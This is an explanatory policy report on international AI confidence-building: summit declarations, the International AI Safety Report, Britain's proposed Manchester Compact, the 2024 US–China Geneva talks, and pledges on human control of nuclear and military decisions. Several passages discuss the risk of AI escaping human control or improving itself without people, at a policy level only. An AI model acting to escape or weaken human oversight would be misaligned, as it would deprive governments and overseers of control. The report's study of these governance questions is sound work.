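| What states undertake | Build a shared understanding of risks; develop their own policies; support safety research | Identify thresholds for severe risk; share tests and good practice | Keep addressing risks to information; continue work on transparency | Continue to cooperate; take note of voluntary projects |
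| Signatories | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined later | 27 states and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 states, the EU and a UN agency; 89 states after later additions |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| China | Signed | Not on the list | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed |

### Did the summits trade safety for signatures?

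The safety content shrank after Seoul as the number of signatories tripled, but the totals don't show that the hosts gained signatures by dropping the warnings, because most of the new signatories had never been offered a stronger text. The official Bletchley list is headed "the countries represented", which means that every government present accepted the warning about catastrophic harm. Paris and New Delhi each drew participants from more than 100 countries.

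The states that were offered texts both with and without warnings of severe risks are better evidence. Of the 28 original Bletchley states, 22 signed the Paris statement and 26 have signed the New Delhi declaration, so nearly all of them were willing to sign either kind. Among important governments, only the United States made choices that suggest the wording mattered, and a change of president complicates even that case. The Biden administration signed both texts that name severe risks. The Trump administration then refused the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration.

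The Paris statement contained no strong language on catastrophe, so the Trump administration can hardly have objected to that. The statement did commit its signatories to a UN-led dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, and it linked AI to sustainability and inequality. The New Delhi text leaves out both UN projects and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". It therefore seems at least as likely that Washington returned because the declaration had dropped its references to global governance as because it had dropped those to risk. The American objection to the UN resolution on military AI in 2025 was also about centralized control.

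Britain's choices are harder to explain by the content of the declarations. It had complained that the Paris statement contained too little on security, then a year later signed a declaration that contained even less. Perhaps the government had given up on getting safety into these texts. It may also have preferred not to break with the United States, since the two countries made the same choice at all four summits.

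It is also unclear whether anyone removed a safety passage from the New Delhi text. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the summit's final day, is nearly identical to the final version and does not mention risk. Any cut must have come earlier, and India may never have drafted such a passage. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter report on the meeting, welcomed a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Many governments that came to New Delhi had no frontier AI companies and more reason to worry about being left without the technology, so a declaration about access rather than safety was not a failure for them.

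The motive doesn't change the effect on confidence between rivals. Russia and Ukraine took note of the same playbook but learned nothing from doing so about each other's view of AI accidents.

### Is this the most widely adopted measure?

The New Delhi declaration has the support of 89 states but acknowledges no risk, so it does not show that acknowledging shared risk is the most widely adopted confidence-building measure for AI. Only the Bletchley and Seoul texts acknowledge severe risk from frontier AI, and together they have the support of 30 states and the EU. The Political Declaration on military AI and the 2023 REAIM Call to Action each drew about twice as many supporters.

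A looser definition of acknowledgment would include many more states but make the count less meaningful. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which recognized that badly designed or malicious systems carry risks. Every member state could therefore be said to have acknowledged shared risk. However, the resolution is mainly about development and human rights, and it does not mention the loss of control that worried the Bletchley signatories.

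The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text in which both the United States and China acknowledge that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. Neither government withdrew its signature. This report grades the acknowledgement as "stated", between rivals as well as allies.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable joint product has been a scientific report that governments did not negotiate. Britain announced this "State of the Science" report at the Bletchley summit, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leading it. A written statement to the UK Parliament said it was meant to build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, where ministers noted its publication and resolved to work together on future reports. The first full edition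 was published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and the second in February 2026.

Bengio chairs a team of independent writers, most of them academics, who review the research and draft the text. An expert panel comments on the drafts, as do reviewers from companies and civil society. Governments, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate the panel's members. The 30 countries that made nominations for the 2025 edition were the 28 states from Bletchley, including the United States and China, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, provides the staff who run the process.

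The chair and the writers decide what the report contains, and they make no policy recommendations. People often compare Bengio's project with the UN's climate panel, but that panel's member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. Bengio's writers can work faster and write more bluntly, but a government that nominates a panelist has not agreed to any sentence in the report.

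The International AI Safety Report is a modest confidence-building measure. Chinese and American nominees read the same drafts and argued about the same evidence. The 2025 edition also recorded where experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A shared record of disagreement may be more useful to two wary governments than a declaration that hides it, because each can see which claims the other's scientists dispute.

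Official support for the International AI Safety Report weakened in 2026. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, the United Kingdom and the EU, backed the second edition, which came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, had backed the first edition but did not back the second, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to *Time* magazine. Researchers at American universities still contributed, so the loss was mostly political.

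The declarations had already stopped supporting Bengio's report. Editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither declaration mentions the report. The Paris signatories instead reaffirmed their plan for a UN scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. That panel has a wider base than the report, but it also covers a broader subject.

### The Manchester Compact

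Britain tried to bring loss of control back into international diplomacy in the autumn of 2026. Its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On November 30 he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and set out four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

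- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham presented the guardrails to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AI companies were already using their models to build the next ones, and Burnham thought the prospect of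 AI improving itself without people had come much closer in recent months. He added that some people in the AI industry thought intervention was needed.

The first guardrail is close to what governments signed at Bletchley. The signatories included all of the G20's 19 member states except Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, so agreement on the principle should be possible. The second and third build on earlier texts too. The Bletchley signatories encouraged developers to be transparent, and the Seoul ministers recognized that governments had a role in promoting credible outside evaluations. Burnham went further by suggesting that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. His call for quick incident reports does not appear in any of the four summit texts and is closer to the incident sharing proposed in the catalogs since 2023.

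The Compact's duties would fall on developers, not on governments toward each other. For it to reassure Beijing about American AI companies, or Washington about Chinese ones, each government would have to trust the experts who checked them. The four guardrails don't specify who those experts would be or whether foreign governments would see their findings. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and these may settle some of those details.

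Another weak point is that Britain is asking other countries to accept principles it has not yet put into a dedicated law for its own developers. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home.

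The two governments that matter most had made their general positions known before Burnham set out the four guardrails. In September, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The guardrails do not require a new body, so that objection need not rule them out. Burnham also took care to credit President Trump with the word "guardrails" when he spoke to the committee.

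China's dispute was with Britain itself. In early November, Britain's cyber security agency forecast that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that such accusations hurt Britain's credibility on AI governance, and called for the UN to write new rules on AI-generated cyber risks (Xinhua, *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK*, 2026). The G20 includes China but is not the UN, and a host that accuses a guest of planning cyberattacks will have trouble acting as a neutral mediator.

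According to a Politico analysis from early December, summarized in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the obstacles also included American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. The Greek headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If the Compact becomes one, with like-minded countries signing and China staying out, it will have the same weakness as the Seoul statement.

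Britain may also be seeking a more direct channel to Beijing. *英軍情六處處長：英國為遏制與人工智能相關的威脅希望與中國建立對話機制* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on December 5 that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had told a forum in Doha that Britain planned a hotline and an incident-reporting system with China to prevent AI threats. Her quoted remarks call only for dialogue, so the hotline needs confirmation from a better source. If confirmed, it would be a bigger step than the Compact, because governments themselves would exchange the warnings.

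## The US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI on May 14, 2024, in Geneva, six months after both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Talks take more effort than signing a summit text, because officials have to explain their policies and listen to complaints about them. The two governments announced no agreement afterwards and did not meet again in this format while President Biden was in office.

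### From Woodside to Geneva

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that he and his Chinese counterpart, the foreign minister Wang Yi, had prepared the proposal for AI talks and put it to their presidents. Biden and Xi Jinping accepted it in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, was two sentences long and did not mention risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement modest and noted that neither side had explained what form the talks would take.

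The leaders may also have considered a hotline. According to a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and Wang seemed convinced at Woodside that the two countries needed a channel for AI emergencies. But both governments announced only talks, so if anyone raised a hotline, it did not become part of the deal.

The AI talks were the slowest of the three main Woodside agreements to start. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that the two countries' top generals spoke by telephone within a month or so, lower-ranking officers met in January, and talks on fentanyl had also begun. Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, did not agree to hold a first meeting on AI until April 2024, in Beijing.

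American officials kept expectations low before the talks. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), one said the talks would focus on "risk and safety" in advanced systems and would not aim at particular deliverables. Officials also told Han (2024), of the *South China Morning Post*, that they expected no joint statement and would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research. They wanted each side to explain how it defined "risk" and "safety" and what it was doing at home. According to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, they also stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation. That ruled out the subject China most wanted to discuss, American restrictions on its access to technology.

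### Who came

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC); Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Foreign policy bodies | White House (NSC), State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
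| Economic and technology bodies | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

Both governments published these lists, which match. The American list is in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024), and Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one.

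Chhabra and Center, who led the US delegation, worked on technology policy, while Yang, the diplomat who led China's, handled relations with the United States. In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (Project Syndicate, August 2024), Karman Lucero took this as a sign that for Beijing the talks were mainly about US–China relations and only secondarily about AI. The rest of the Chinese delegation complicates that reading, because it included the agencies that would have had to carry out an agreement. The Cyberspace Administration had issued China's only binding national rules on AI, and the other three technology and planning bodies also worked on AI policy.

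Sources disagree about how much the Americans knew about the technology. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington brought technical experts and Beijing brought foreign policy experts. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technical expertise was "sorely lacking" because generalists from the State Department and the NSC staffed the channel. Singer and Asia Society may be using different standards. Chhabra and Center were more specialized in technology than Yang, but neither ran an office that tested AI models. The Commerce Department had such an office, the US AI Safety Institute, as well as the office that restricted chip exports to China, but neither government said which Commerce officials went to Geneva.

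Neither side listed its defense ministry, and the Chinese foreign ministry sent its North America department instead of its arms control department. The delegations were therefore poorly suited to discuss the mostly military measures in the CNAS catalog, but better suited to the civilian measures that Shoker and colleagues had proposed, such as sharing information about incidents or model evaluations.

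### The two readouts

About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). The next day, each government published its own summary of the meeting.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | Concern about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | Protest at US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
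| Risk | The sides exchanged views on their approaches to safety and risk management; AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy for people to benefit from it | Both sides recognized that AI brings opportunities and risks; AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global governance | Keep building a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should take the leading role |
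| Next steps | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | Both sides recommitted to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside |

Each government reported only its own complaint. Watson did not explain what misuse she meant, according to the Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. China's protest was easier to interpret, since the United States had limited sales of advanced chips to China and Biden had ordered curbs on American investment in Chinese AI.

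The only view on AI itself that either government attributed to both sides was that it brings opportunities and risks, which is far weaker than the warning they had signed at Bletchley. Neither readout mentions losing control of an AI system. Their stated positions on governance were compatible, since China had joined the consensus on the American-drafted UN resolution two months earlier, but they disagreed over who should lead. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) explains that Beijing wanted a stronger UN role partly to keep American companies and the American government from dominating the rules, while Washington put most of its effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

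The original Chinese text calls the event the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies that more would follow, though this is easy to miss in English. The United States committed only to keeping lines of communication open.

### Was it worth holding?

Those who thought the talks worthwhile mostly argued that the two countries had to start somewhere. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Manoj Harjani conceded that mid-level officials had met with no expectation of tangible results, but he thought the meeting set a precedent for talks that could improve mutual understanding and reduce the risk of miscommunication. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, called the meeting a crucial step, though they wanted much more cooperation to follow. The practical case for comparing definitions is that a warning may cause more alarm than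 it prevents if Washington reports an AI "incident" and Beijing does not know what Americans count as one.

The Geneva talks probably did not produce shared definitions. Neither government published a definition or reported that the two had agreed on one, and in 2026 Godek and Elmgren were still proposing a forum where officials could agree on what the terms meant.

The critics attribute the outcome to the two sides' different aims. Singer writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese treated its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese officials also suggested joint AI research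 projects, which Washington had ruled out before the meeting.

The attendees were speaking two years later, and their "high hopes" fit poorly with the modest aims American officials had announced beforehand. Their description of the Chinese position is more credible, because Chinese sources support the main point. Beijing included its protest in its own readout, and Chinese experts defended the protest. One of them told the state-run Global Times that the delegation had objected because the United States tended to "weaponize" AI to hold back China's development.

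According to Lucero, many Chinese experts thought Washington was negotiating in bad faith or trying to lock China into second place. Extreme risks seemed distant to them, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

Accounts differ more on whether Chinese officials really thought the risks remote. Sullivan believed they did, and said they were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that AI would soon match people at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that Beijing was as uninterested in such systems, or as ignorant of their dangers, as it claimed. China's signature at Bletchley gives Remler some support, since it shows that the government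 had acknowledged possible catastrophic harm the previous November. But Beijing could have accepted that the risk existed and still considered it less pressing than its supply of chips.

The critics' assessment is the better supported of the two, since each government's readout shows what it had come to complain about. But the meeting was not necessarily worthless, as the naval talks behind the Incidents at Sea agreement also began slowly. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst, who told the Associated Press that the real test of Geneva would be whether the talks continued. They did not continue, so Geneva failed that test.

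Dialogue is one of the measures in the catalogs, so the Geneva talks get the grade "used", although the two rivals held them only once and then let the dialogue lapse. The talks match the proposals only loosely, because the CNAS and UNIDIR catalogs mainly proposed talks between militaries. The Geneva talks did not lead directly to a hotline, an exchange of incident reports or a joint exercise.

One possible result of the talks is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima that November. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing it. The evidence for that is thin. According to The Japan Times, officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, but Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* reported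 that the Geneva talks were not thought to have covered decisions about using nuclear weapons. The officials may have shared the concern without discussing how to address it.

### The second round

In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in further talks. He suggested that the two governments could exchange information on how they were aligning frontier AI with human values.

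Sullivan and Wang discussed a second round of AI talks near Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. By contrast, both governments mentioned a planned call between military commanders, which the Americans expected "in the near future".

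By then the American election was ten weeks away, and Biden would leave office in less than five months. Sullivan thought Xi and Wang sincerely believed in cooperation on AI but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. Beijing may also have wanted to wait and see who would win the election, though Chinese officials did not say so.

The change of president then ended the talks. Harjani had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend them. Sullivan said he urged the incoming team to continue them, but that its approach to AI was "far more laissez-faire" and it didn't seem interested. Sullivan has an interest in blaming his successors, but he is right on the main fact, since the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk in 2025.

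Asia Society puts more weight on bureaucracy, arguing that the channel lapsed mainly because it depended on diplomats and NSC staff, who leave with a president, rather than on institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. The State Department's envoy post also disappeared in the transition, while the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. Dependence on departing staff explains why the talks were easy to drop, but probably not why nobody revived them sooner. Asia Society found that both governments still lacked the right institutions in mid-2026, after Trump and Xi had decided to resume talks. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the two countries nonetheless agreed in September on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

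## Human control of nuclear and other military decisions, from Lima to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held their last meeting in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, six months after the Geneva talks. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said that Xi and Donald Trump, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed on a human role in every kind of major military operation, but no text of that agreement is public.

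### The pledge before Lima

The CNAS catalog of January 2021 included a nuclear pledge, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up, proposed almost the same thing that month. The commission wanted key states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to talk separately with Russia and China about how AI might affect a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from an American advocacy group. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, argued for a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers, on the grounds that an informal text would lower the political stakes, require no state to give up any capability, and be easy to revise as the technology changed.

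In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), pledged to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. They made the pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for an NPT conference. It covers the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader before the decision, as well as the steps between the order and the launch, but each government judges for itself which actions are "critical".

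The nuclear passage that Washington dropped from its Political Declaration in November 2023 was based on this commitment. Bonnie Jenkins, who oversaw arms control at the State Department, said then that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion and that the passage might have become "a stumbling block" for states considering endorsing the text.

That same month, press reports ahead of the Woodside summit predicted that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command. They did not, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* offers two explanations. The governments had hardly ever discussed military AI with each other, and the United States had already bound itself, so it was offering China nothing new in return. Beijing may also have thought less of the idea because a rival had proposed it, a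 bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly repeated the American request, saying that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", as TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control* reported. In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which used the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons.

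China accepted the sentence in Lima two months later. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the negotiations took more than a year, although he told PBS a month afterwards that they took "nearly a year". The longer figure fits better with the reports from before Woodside. He said China delayed because its officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would put some visible distance between Beijing and Moscow.

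A reporter in Lima asked Jake Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. He replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one (Sullivan 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). China may not have moved far, though, because the Lima sentence is narrower than the Seoul wording.

### The Lima readouts compared

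The two governments issued the Lima sentence in separate readouts, though Sullivan later called it a joint statement. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) on the morning of November 17, Beijing time, and its spokesperson added *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) about three and a half hours later.

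| | White House | China, morning readout | China, spokesperson at noon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the presidents did | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical | Identical |
| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems" |
| AI safety | "improve AI safety" | Absent | "make AI safer" |
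| Risks of military AI | "consider carefully the potential risks" | Absent | "seriously consider potential risks" |
| Developing military AI | "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

All three texts use the same ten words on nuclear weapons, so the diplomats had probably agreed on the wording in advance. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" means little, since the Chinese texts are English translations and the verb may be the translator's choice.

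The morning readout understates what China accepted. On AI in general, it includes only the parts about international cooperation and "AI for good", which suit Beijing best. By noon the ministry had added the rest of what was in the American version, including the passage on military AI, without explaining why it had been missing.

None of the three nuclear sentences contains the words "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short news item, adds a reference to AI, saying that humans must keep control "instead of AI". Read literally, the official sentence would also rule out a launch by a simple automatic trigger without AI.

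### What the sentence leaves open

The presidents agreed on human control of one step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear command system does a great deal before and after that step, and the Lima wording allows AI in all of the following:

- Early warning: software may judge whether a radar track is a missile.
- Intelligence analysis: software may estimate whether a rival is getting ready to strike.
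- Targeting advice: software may draw up the options that a leader chooses from, and rank them.
- Delegated authority: the sentence doesn't specify which human. A leader could pass the decision to a commander, or approve in advance a launch under set conditions and argue that a human had decided.

It also doesn't mention uncrewed aircraft or submarines that carry nuclear weapons, which the CNAS catalog proposed banning.

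A made-up example shows why early warning matters. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real nuclear attack in any given hour is 1 in 10,000. An AI system that combines satellite and radar data catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours without an attack. Over 100,000 such crisis hours, the system would catch nearly all of about 10 real attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore roughly 1 in 11, even though an aide could truthfully say the system catches 99 percent of attacks.

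A second AI system then raises the alarm too. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first system's, the two would give a false alarm together only once in a million quiet hours, and the chance of a real attack rises to about 99 percent. But if developers trained both systems on the same data, both may misread the same reflection off a cloud. In the worst case, they always fail together, so the second alarm adds no information and the chance of a real attack is still 1 in 11.

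The president has a few minutes to decide and hears that two warning systems agree. Nobody in the room knows whether their errors are independent. The president believes the warning and orders a launch. The warning was false, triggered by a cloud, and the launch starts a nuclear war. The order still fully complies with the Lima statement because a human made the decision.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes this general point, warning that AI across the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. The 2022 commitment by the three Western powers is better on this score because it requires human involvement in informing the decision. An officer who compares the alarm with the raw radar data might catch the mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, keeping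 a human "in the loop" has meant roughly this in nuclear practice, with people checking and analyzing the warning systems' output as well as making the launch decision. But an officer who merely reads the software's conclusion aloud would also meet the 2022 requirement for human involvement.

### American law and the other nuclear powers

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, so the warning system in the example could be lawful.

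The United States maintained its pledge after the change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration told NPT members that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This follows the broad formula of 2022 rather than the narrower one from Lima.

Russia has made no joint statement with Washington on the subject. It told the UN that it considers human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", and that the human who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. In its own report to the NPT conference in 2026, Russia wrote that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top military and political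 leaders. (Both Russian quotations come from unofficial machine translations.) This wording promises less than human control, and because Russia made the statement alone, it does not owe any other government an explanation of what it means.

All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes, including Russia, have endorsed human control in some form. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan supports the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea, the other two states with nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, it found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

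### The UN vote of December 2025

Many governments had already gone on record in support of human control, but none of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted for a UN resolution on it.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones. It then goes much further and "demands" human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear powers to publish doctrines stating that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they ensure this. It also calls for confidence-building measures on the subject. The preamble names specific dangers, including biased training data, hallucinations and shorter response times.

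The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

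France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave their reason in committee a month before the final vote. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) said that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their promise of human control. The complaint is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and the reduction of nuclear risks, but not for early warning or communications, where the United States has decided to allow AI. The three countries may also have disliked being told to publish how their command systems work, though they did not say so.

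Russia's vote is at least consistent with its dislike of undefined terms, since the resolution does not define "human control and oversight" either. Washington also objected that autumn to centralized global control of AI, but that objection concerned the companion resolution on military AI in general. China neither supported nor opposed the resolution, although the text cited China's own statement with approval.

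These votes show that governments willing to promise human control in their own words were unwilling to let a majority of other states decide what the promise should cover and how they should account for it. They don't show that the nuclear powers have abandoned the principle. States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons in early December 2026, at a UN conference that the nuclear powers did not attend.

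### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the president's trip.

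Bessent described the agreement's scope in different ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions that SI makes" and at another that it covered only "major military actions". His clearest statement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

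The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone, not to an agreement between the two men, and doesn't mention military operations. In the same report, Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

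Neither government has published an agreed text. Bessent told CNBC that "it says that both sides agree", which might refer to a document, but a passing phrase in an interview is weak evidence that one exists. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since Xi may have said more than Xinhua reported. But for now Bessent, whose department does not command troops, is the only source for the military half of the understanding.

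If the leaders did agree to what Bessent described, it goes well beyond Lima because it covers conventional forces, but it is also much weaker. Requiring humans to be "involved" is less strict than requiring human "control". A general who approves a campaign on Monday is involved in it, even if AI systems then pick every target until Friday. It is hard to think of a government that would start a major operation with no human involved. Horowitz and Scharre worried about small incidents, such as a single autonomous ship or drone firing when nobody meant it to, which an understanding about "major" operations would not cover.

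The nuclear pledge counts as "stated" between rivals because both governments published it in the same words. They have not yet done that for the Shenzhen understanding, so it counts only as "discussed". They have an early opportunity to publish it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

### Is a cheap pledge worth having?

The people who negotiated the Lima statement did not claim that it stopped anything. Sullivan said that day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and he has since called the agreement "relatively low hanging fruit". The United States accepted no limits beyond those it had already accepted in 2022.

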